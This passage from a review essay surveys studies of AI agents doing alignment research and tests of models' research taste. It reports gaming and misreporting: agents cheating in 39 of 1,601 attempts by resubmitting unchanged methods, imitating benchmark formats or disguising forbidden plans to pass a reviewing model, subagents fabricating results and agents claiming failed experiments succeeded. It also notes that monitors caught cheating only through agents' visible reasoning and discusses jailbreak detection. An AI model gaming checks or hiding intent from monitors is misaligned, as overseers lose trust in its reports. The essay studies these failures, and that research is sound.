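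Averages can also make the agents' advantage over humans look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human proposal closed about two-thirds of the gap. The central idea of both methods was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

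A second experiment tested whether human ideas were useful as starting points. In 30 runs, agents began from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Starting directions had mattered in the weak-to-strong study, and the difference may be that the later agents had a survey of published methods to draw on. Although the agents did not need new advice from a researcher, they relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed built on a single published technique.

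### Limits of the ten-failure study

Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams working on jailbreaks with one benchmark each also made large gains, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks.

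Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On deception, the untrained model received a Petri rating of 7.5, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. That gap is within the margin of error, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have had little effect on how the model behaved.

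The ability checks could rule out a collapse in ability, but they were also too loose to rule out a substantial loss. In an appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues report that the selected methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

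In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the best evidence in either study that the approach could work on a commercial model. However, the trial covered only the ten failures, and the agent had been optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their improvements would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

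Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts. The monitors could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents often stated their intent to cheat there, so a more secretive agent might have escaped detection.

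### What people supplied

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong training with two chosen models | Ten failures, each defined as a specific behavior, and a model for each |
| Score | PGR | Progress on three to five benchmarks, with checks on general ability |
| Held-out tests | Mathematics and code data, and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | A hidden benchmark for each failure, Petri audits and larger models |
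| Starting directions | A vague one for each agent | None in the main runs; a human idea in 30 others |

People did more in the weak-to-strong study than propose research directions, though Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that this was their only meaningful role. They also had to decide that PGR was worth raising, notice that the mathematics and code tasks were too easy to game, and disqualify the entries that cheated, and this other work makes up most of the table. The later study suggests that agents can do without human directions where there is a large literature to draw on, but it gives no evidence that they can do without people to choose the score.

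Researchers who choose a score for agents to improve must also decide what must not get worse. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. Their highest-scoring version reached 48, but it was less useful because it refused more harmless requests. The researchers had set a rule against this in advance, so they rejected that version. The best version they accepted scored 21.6.

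### Can agents automate the rest of alignment research?

Wen and colleagues conclude that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes a program can grade. Both studies support this, although each new model or dataset still needs its own test. Anthropic rejects the stronger conclusion that its models are now general-purpose alignment scientists, because most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success. But it gives two reasons to expect agents to take on more of the field.

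Running many experiments might make up for poor research taste. An agent that can't tell which of 150 ideas is promising can try them all, and this worked in both studies. But trying everything is practical only if each trial takes little compute. At 30 minutes each, 150 training runs take 75 GPU-hours. If testing each method took three days on a GPU, the same number of runs would take 450 GPU-days. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when models work on their own for days. They suggest training models to forecast which methods will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones, but agents would then need research taste.

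Anthropic also argues that agents could discover weak-to-strong methods that work in many domains. Developers could then use those methods to train models for fuzzier work, such as planning research projects or judging safety proposals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate performance on the fuzzy task, nobody can directly measure whether the training carried over to it. Success across many domains with known answers would be encouraging but not enough, because a method that works in one domain can fail in another, as happened with the method that worked on mathematics but not on code.

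Bowkis and colleagues also argue that the central question of alignment, whether an advanced AI would act against people's interests, can't be tested directly, because nobody can safely give such a system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. In most sciences, later experiments expose a bad judgment, but a mistaken verdict that an AI system is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone found the error.

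So far, people have devised the scores that agents have raised, and Bowkis and colleagues give PGR as an example. If agents begin to devise scores too, a hidden flaw in a score would affect all the research that relies on it. The single-benchmark experiments show how this could happen on a small scale. The agents made real progress on their one benchmark, and the researchers discovered that this progress meant little only because they had other benchmarks to compare it with.

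The share of alignment research that agents can take over therefore depends partly on how many of its questions people can turn into sound tests. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would build a realistic evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Such a tool would give agents more problems to work on, but someone would still have to notice the failure and decide whether the new test measured it.

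## Tests of whether models can choose good research before it is run

Agents that cannot try every idea need research taste, and several groups have tested whether models have it. Their results conflict, partly because the groups judge research by different standards.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

The first large comparison of human and AI research ideas was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas on seven topics. A system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them. Then 79 researchers reviewed ideas from both sources without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

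In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 people, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared. With a finished paper, reviewers can see whether the method worked instead of having to guess from the idea.

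Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so neither study is strong evidence about current models. The follow-up is still a good reason to distrust ratings of untested ideas. An idea that seems novel because nobody has tried it may have gone untried because it doesn't work.

### Comparison with later publications

Published papers record what researchers chose to do. *TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt to use this record, measured research taste by how quickly a paper gathers citations. It found that models were bad at predicting citation speed, but also suggested that this may be a flawed measure of taste.

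*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares many agents with a whole research community. Agents running on six language models searched literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers that people published in the same areas from January to August 2026.

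One comparison uses the works cited. If a proposal and a paper each cite 30 works and have 10 in common, they share 10 of 50 distinct works, so their similarity is 0.2. To score well, a group of agents must write proposals that each resemble some human paper and together cover the sources of most human papers.

The other comparison covers ideas. A language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge model then assesses whether a proposal and a paper match under each heading. Headings where matches are rarer count for more. Each has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of human papers that match a similar human paper under that heading. If half of them match on type of contribution and one in sixteen on research plan, those headings have weights of 1 and 4.

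Human papers don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other to set a human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. They often chose the same problem and motivation as a human paper, but seldom the same approach or research plan.

A proposal that matches no paper might still be a good idea that nobody has had yet. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed the papers most on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests the agents were mostly proposing weaker research rather than finding neglected opportunities, although the experts were again judging work that nobody had carried out.

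The human level is probably somewhat too demanding, because people writing in 2026 could respond to new models and to each other's latest results, while the agents had only the literature up to 2025. The models also weren't the best available. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developers all had stronger, more expensive models.

One result also casts doubt on the measure itself. In machine learning systems, agents that could read each other's proposals reached 44% of the human level on ideas when they ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025. Agents running on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 17%. Llama 4 Scout probably doesn't have the best taste of the three, and vaguer proposals may be easier to match.

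### Running everything the agents propose

Another way to test taste is to run all of an agent's proposals, including those it ranks last. Kanke did this in October 2026 with six models and seven NLP papers. The papers were all about two months old or less, so that agents would find little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, proposing five small experiments each time. It worked once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies, in which two proposed experiments, a third criticized them and a fourth made the final selection. One model's provider refused the requests for one paper, which left 415 experiments.

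Every proposal was a pre-registration that stated a hypothesis, a method, and a threshold that one number had to pass. The agent then gave the probability that each result would pass its threshold and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent wrote and ran the code for each experiment, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU. Three auditor models judged whether each experiment was sound, meaning valid and faithful to its registration, and rated its research value. Two other judges searched for earlier work to decide whether each experiment was new.

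Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Reviewer models judged that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper and weren't obvious, meaning few researchers would have listed them as follow-ups. Only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. Agents often had the same idea. Given a paper on generating text faster, the four strongest models all began with the same check of the paper's correctness argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

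The agents were less successful at choosing among their own proposals. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than picking the experiment the agent had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them all in roughly the order they had written them, so the 38% is weak evidence that they can choose well.

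#### How good the forecasts were

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Here *N* is the number of experiments, *pᵢ* is the probability given to experiment *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if its result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 for perfect foresight and 0.25 for always saying 50%. Suppose an agent gives five experiments probabilities of 80%, 60%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and only the first and third pass. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.15. Someone who said 40% for all five would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.24.

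The agents scored 0.192 (lower is better). The baseline, which gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers, scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts contained some information. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five registrations did about as well, so the agent's reading and searching had apparently taught it little about how its own experiments would turn out. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better score, 0.179.

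The table combines each model's work alone and as a team. The counts are out of 70 experiments, or 65 for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column is the score a forecaster would get by predicting the model's overall pass rate for every experiment, though nobody would know that rate in advance.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new | Not obvious and beyond the paper | Passed the threshold | Brier score | Brier score from the pass rate alone |
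|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41 | 42 | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37 | 7 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 | 10 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47 | 42 | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 13 | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8 | 12 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |

GPT-6 Astra had by far the best Brier score, though this is partly because its experiments seldom passed, which made them easier to forecast. GPT-6 Luna scored worse than a constant forecast would have.

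The pass rates are a poor measure of taste, because the agents set their own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the other models mostly compared a single estimate with it. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Rewarding agents for passing their own tests would encourage them to set easy ones.

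#### Models as judges of models

Models produced every label in Kanke's study, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. In a check on ten experiments, the auditors caught eight of ten planted errors and raised no false alarms. They were less consistent on subtler questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For pairs of auditors, it was 0.56 to 0.69 on research value and 0.09 to 0.32 on whether an experiment was faithful to its registration. For the two novelty judges, it was 0.27.

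Auditors and agents may also share weaknesses. Like the agents, the auditors ranked obvious follow-ups higher. They also saw the results before judging the experiments, and tended to prefer those that had passed. If agents and auditors have the same preferences, some of their agreement reflects those preferences rather than the quality of the research.

No human researchers did the same task, so nobody knows whether 38% is a poor result. An experienced researcher might pick the auditors' favorite experiment 50% of the time, or no more often than the agents did. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless of the ranking, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

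### Judging other people's proposals

Supervisors and funders have to judge research they didn't propose. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

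At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second shared that preference only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements someone had misread a proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. More careful reading would not settle these last two kinds of disagreement.

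To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the key 77% of the time, based on scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The 92 pairs were unusually clear cases, and experts would agree much less on ordinary pairs.

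The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst agreed on about 41%. A model that guesses has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so it will usually score between 40% and 60%. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence that it can do better than chance. Its improvement with longer reasoning is somewhat more convincing. It scored only 48% at low effort and did better when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning also helped when it scored proposals one at a time.

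Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks. The test is so small that differences of a few points between models mean little.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told them not to focus on. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. So at least part of the gap between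 models and researchers comes from models using the wrong criterion rather than from bad taste.

The human judgments were also quick. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A preference formed in six minutes is a reasonable guide to what researchers find promising, but it is less clear that it predicts which project would succeed.

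Models also tend to approve too much when they judge a single proposal. *SoundnessBench* (2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B approved all of the proposals that experts considered sound, but also 94.6% of those they considered weak. A prompt that told the model to be more critical reduced its approval of weak proposals to 44.4%, but also reduced its approval of sound ones to 74.4%. LLaMA-3.3-70B is an old model, and newer ones may be more critical. The bias matters wherever an agent relies on a model's reviews during a project.

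Models can also judge research proposals poorly outside machine learning. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on research pitches in management and found that they did barely better than chance. Models that the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did better.

### Choosing the next experiment after seeing the last

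Researchers usually use the result of one experiment to choose the next, rather than committing to five in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this step-by-step judgment and finds that the best model is already better at it than human experts.

Two agents divide the work so that judgment is tested separately from engineering. The model being tested, called the Researcher, may only describe experiments and interpret results. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, comes with 40 hours of computing on one H100. The Researcher sees a score on validation data, but its final result comes from a held-out test.

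Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to play the role of Researcher under the same conditions. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to read about their task's field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

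The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score.

If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would reach the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to about 35 hours down to 9. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

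A small advantage can produce a large multiplier. Suppose an expert's score after *t* hours is *t*/(*t* + 3), which rises quickly and then levels off. The expert reaches 0.93 after 40 hours. A model that scores 10% higher at every point would reach 0.93 in about 16 hours, a multiplier of 2.4. The real learning curves may have other shapes, but Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar contrast in their data. The models' final scores relative to the expert have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The three-month figure is therefore a good guide to how much computing time better choices can save, but not to how much better the resulting research is.

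In RE-Bench, fast coding could make up for poor choices. *TasteVal* avoids this problem by giving everyone the same Coder, so the model's advantage must come from its choice and interpretation of experiments, or from sticking at the task longer than a person would. But someone else had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, with quick feedback, and note that this may overstate progress. When every experiment returns a score, a researcher with mediocre instincts can still do well by learning quickly from mistakes.

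### Weak judgment or uneven judgment

Across these tests, engineering ability doesn't guarantee good judgment. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) ranks 11 models on choosing between possible next steps in long tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing real software problems. GPT-5.5 came eighth on SWE-bench Verified but second on choosing steps, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth on SWE-bench Verified and tenth on choosing steps. The two abilities tend to go together, but with only 11 models the correlation could be anything from 0.04 to 0.89.

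It is more doubtful whether current models have weak judgment in general. *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* suggest that they do, but *TasteVal* suggests that the best model has overtaken experts. The most obvious difference is that the model can correct a bad guess after an hour in *TasteVal*, whereas in *TASTE* it never learns that it was wrong. The tests also define success differently. A model could be good at finding experiments that work but bad at predicting what safety researchers like. Because those researchers often disagree, failing to predict their preferences would not always be a sign of weak judgment.

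Models also rank differently on different tests. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra proposed 42 experiments that were not obvious and went beyond the paper, while Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 10, yet Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier in *TasteVal*. Reviewers in Kanke's study were also more likely to recommend a larger follow-up for experiments proposed by Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 than for those proposed by the two GPT models that took more risks. A laboratory might choose one model to check a new paper's claims and another to propose unexpected ideas.

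Studies disagree more directly about which part of research is hard for models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find a good direction but not a good approach. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report nearly the opposite in political economy, where they compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This may be because political economy has a fairly standard set of study designs, while a machine learning paper often has to invent its method. It may also be because Hall and Myers tested the newest models, while *IdeaTaste* mostly used cheaper ones. Kanke's results are closer to Hall and Myers's, since strong models in that study designed plenty of sound experiments but seldom opened a new direction.

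Kanke proposes a test that could partly show whether models can choose good research before it is run. An agent would divide a fixed budget among its own experiments, so spending more on one would leave less for the others. It could change its plans after the first results, and human researchers would get the same budget for comparison.

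## Whole research projects graded by experts

Tests of research taste usually isolate one kind of choice. In a whole project, an agent chooses experiments, runs them, interprets the results and revises its plans, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. This makes a whole project a better test of research judgment but harder to grade, because an open question has no known answer to compare the agent's conclusions against.

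Some developers have relied on peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI entered three papers by its AI Scientist system in a workshop at ICLR, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues regard such results as weak evidence. NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers also cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes.

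### Two questions with unpublished answers

A shadow evaluation replaces these reviewers with people who have already spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues worked with the researchers behind two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026. Each paper's authors wrote down a central question from it without hinting at promising approaches, helped set a sufficient budget, and later graded the agent's paper on a conference review form.

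The first project, Personas, tested whether developers can split a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For example, researchers can train a copy of a model to be cheerful, then subtract the original weights from the new ones. Adding this difference to the original model makes it more cheerful. The agent had to find out whether several such differences could be combined, and whether they affected behavior that nobody had trained.

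The second project, TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly, such as when a hospital switches units of measurement.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in a scaffold called OpenClaw and could check its spending and remaining time at any point. Both papers clearly failed, even though people intervened three times to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask the agents to rewrite their nearly unreadable drafts.

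| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

### The Personas project over six days

The Personas agent's literature review impressed the human authors, and its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. It planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours before settling on one. Instead, it tried the first method, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours, ignoring the other two methods.

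The agent set out to show that a trained trait carries over to untrained behavior. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim within the first ten hours. It then used far more computing power to confirm the negative result than it had used to look for a positive one. It repeated the experiment on several sizes of one model and on a model from another family.

The agent's own AI reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10, so the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. One compared its method with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. When both methods had the same training budget, the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. This was a good experiment, and a researcher who had run it on the second day could have chosen a new direction. The agent instead kept its direction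 and narrowed its claims.

It reported that the paper was finished when its own review still rated the paper below a "weak accept". After the extension, it devoted nine hours and three GPUs to a new method, which failed decisively. It recorded the failure and stopped, having used just over a third of its model budget.

The finished paper had one potentially interesting result. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful advice can make it misbehave more broadly, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. David Africa, the grader, saw little else of value. The agent had studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) that seemed hand-picked, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a fixed list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more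 cheerful words, so the measure could show success even if little else had changed.

### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the logs. The most basic was poor judgment about what publishable research requires. Both agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-made or artificial datasets and treated a negative result as a discovery. If an idea would improve a score by five points, but the experiment is so small that its standard error is also five points, a standard significance test would detect the improvement only about 17% of the time. A researcher who gave the idea a 50% chance of working before the experiment should still give it 47% after a null result. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas this quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

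The agents were also uncreative when they found flaws in their work. They mostly responded to a weak experiment by adding qualifications, when a good response might be to design a stronger test or ask the question differently. In its final review of the Personas paper, the agent's own reviewer complained about a 40-line passage answering objections no one had raised.

The clearest failure to backtrack came in the TabPFN project. The agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. It concluded that no suitable alarm based on the model's internal workings could exist, and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals is little evidence that all others would fail. The instructions may have contributed,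 because the agent had to hand in a paper and could not simply report that it had failed. But it could have started a subagent with no memory of the earlier attempts, which it seldom did.

The agents also judged their resources poorly. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from human writing, which reflects how much a person can do. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, so it shouldn't stop working just because the deadline is seven hours away.

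The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules it acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had one paid credit for its strongest reviewing tool, and only one agent used it. A likely cause is that instructions can get lost when the scaffold shortens the record of a long project.

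The five categories overlap, and the study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs or reasoned badly. The remedy depends on the cause, so a fresh start might be enough for an agent locked into a belief, but an agent that lacks ideas needs better ones from another source.

### What the agents did well

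The agents ran hundreds of experiments, compiled finished papers and retrieved reviews by email. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The coauthors were too pessimistic about engineering but mostly right about shortcuts, since ten of twelve had predicted that agents would take them.

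The agents were also honest. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model calls and the code and found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. When a second experiment seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen gave the agent's paper the lowest possible grade but commended its honesty about limitations.

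The research was bad despite this honesty. A paper could report every number correctly and still draw far too broad a conclusion. A supervisor who checked only for fabrication would have passed both papers.

### How agents respond to AI reviewers

Both agents could consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later.

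| Project | Expert's objection | Agent's final AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may be measuring topic |
| TabPFN | A few failures don't show that nothing can work | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish a general negative |
| TabPFN | The paper adds little to earlier work | The paper largely confirms what people already believed |

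The experts and the AI reviews differed mainly in emphasis. The experts treated poor choices of data as fatal, while the AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints. An agent that works through twenty criticisms one at a time can fix eighteen and still have a worthless paper. The AI reviews were also too mild, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

The reviewer rejected both papers, but both were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognized bad research or would have rejected anything. Testing it on the experts' own papers, and on others of known quality, would help separate the two explanations.

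Other automated reviewers sometimes accept weak papers. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that automated review in one study accepted 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems, and that human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. In the shadow evaluations, an external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' other reviewers were much more critical, but both agents gave the favorable review too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

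Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, measured how much a favorable review from this tool is worth. They ran it on 200 papers by people that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. The tool favored 76% of the accepted papers, but also 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so the chance that a paper with a favorable review is one that ICLR accepted is

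(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 0.41.

The review raises the chance from 32% to 41%, which is too little to outweigh several rejections.

Agents can make good use of AI criticism about how to measure something. In the three runs that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes, a critic raised 21 to 26 points per run, and the agents adopted most of them. In one run, the agent had planned to judge its method by how smooth a curve looked. After the criticism, it instead counted false alarms and missed events in later years, which it had not used for calibration. The agents also checked the earlier work that the critic cited before relying on it. But the criticism never led an agent to change its research question. Similarly, the Personas agent ran the experiments its reviewer requested but did not reconsider the project.

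### Four attempts with older models

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier projects. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled different stages, from generating ideas to outlining the paper, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The system generated ideas from more than 135 published papers. Trehan and Chopra chose four after asking the people who wrote the original papers to comment on some of the ideas.

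Three projects failed, and engineering was a much bigger problem than in the shadow evaluations. One project was supposed to combine a planning method called tree search with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The coding agent replaced tree search with a simpler, standard method, so the project no longer tested its original idea. The test environment was also too easy to show whether the new method was better than the baseline, since both avoided every accident.

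In another project, the agent accidentally gave its baseline system zeros instead of rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below its published level. The agent then tested its hypothesis against this baseline. The mistake began in the code, but an experienced researcher would have recognized that any comparison with this baseline would be meaningless.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreak prompts by asking the model the same thing several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. If a fraction *pₖ* of the answers falls into group *k*, the measure is the entropy

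*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*.

Trehan and Chopra's system predicted that jailbreaks would produce responses with high entropy. Two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive answer, for example, give 1.52 bits, while five refusals give zero. But the detector missed between 85% and 98% of jailbreaks. Well-trained models tend to refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector treated this consistency as a sign that the prompt was harmless.

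The system responded by changing its research question from whether the detector worked to why it failed. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer found the work sound but narrow, and gave it a borderline accept.

The TabPFN agent also turned a failed method into a negative-results paper, but the jailbreak paper explained its failure and limited its conclusion to one version of the detector. It also had to meet a lower standard than a NeurIPS paper. It had more human help too, as people noticed that some outputs were degenerate and toned down a draft that emphasized the positive results. Trehan and Chopra's agents often claimed success when experiments had failed, while Opus 4.8 repeatedly withdrew its claims.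 The difference may come from better models, or just from stricter instructions to check results.

### A larger sample of 117 papers

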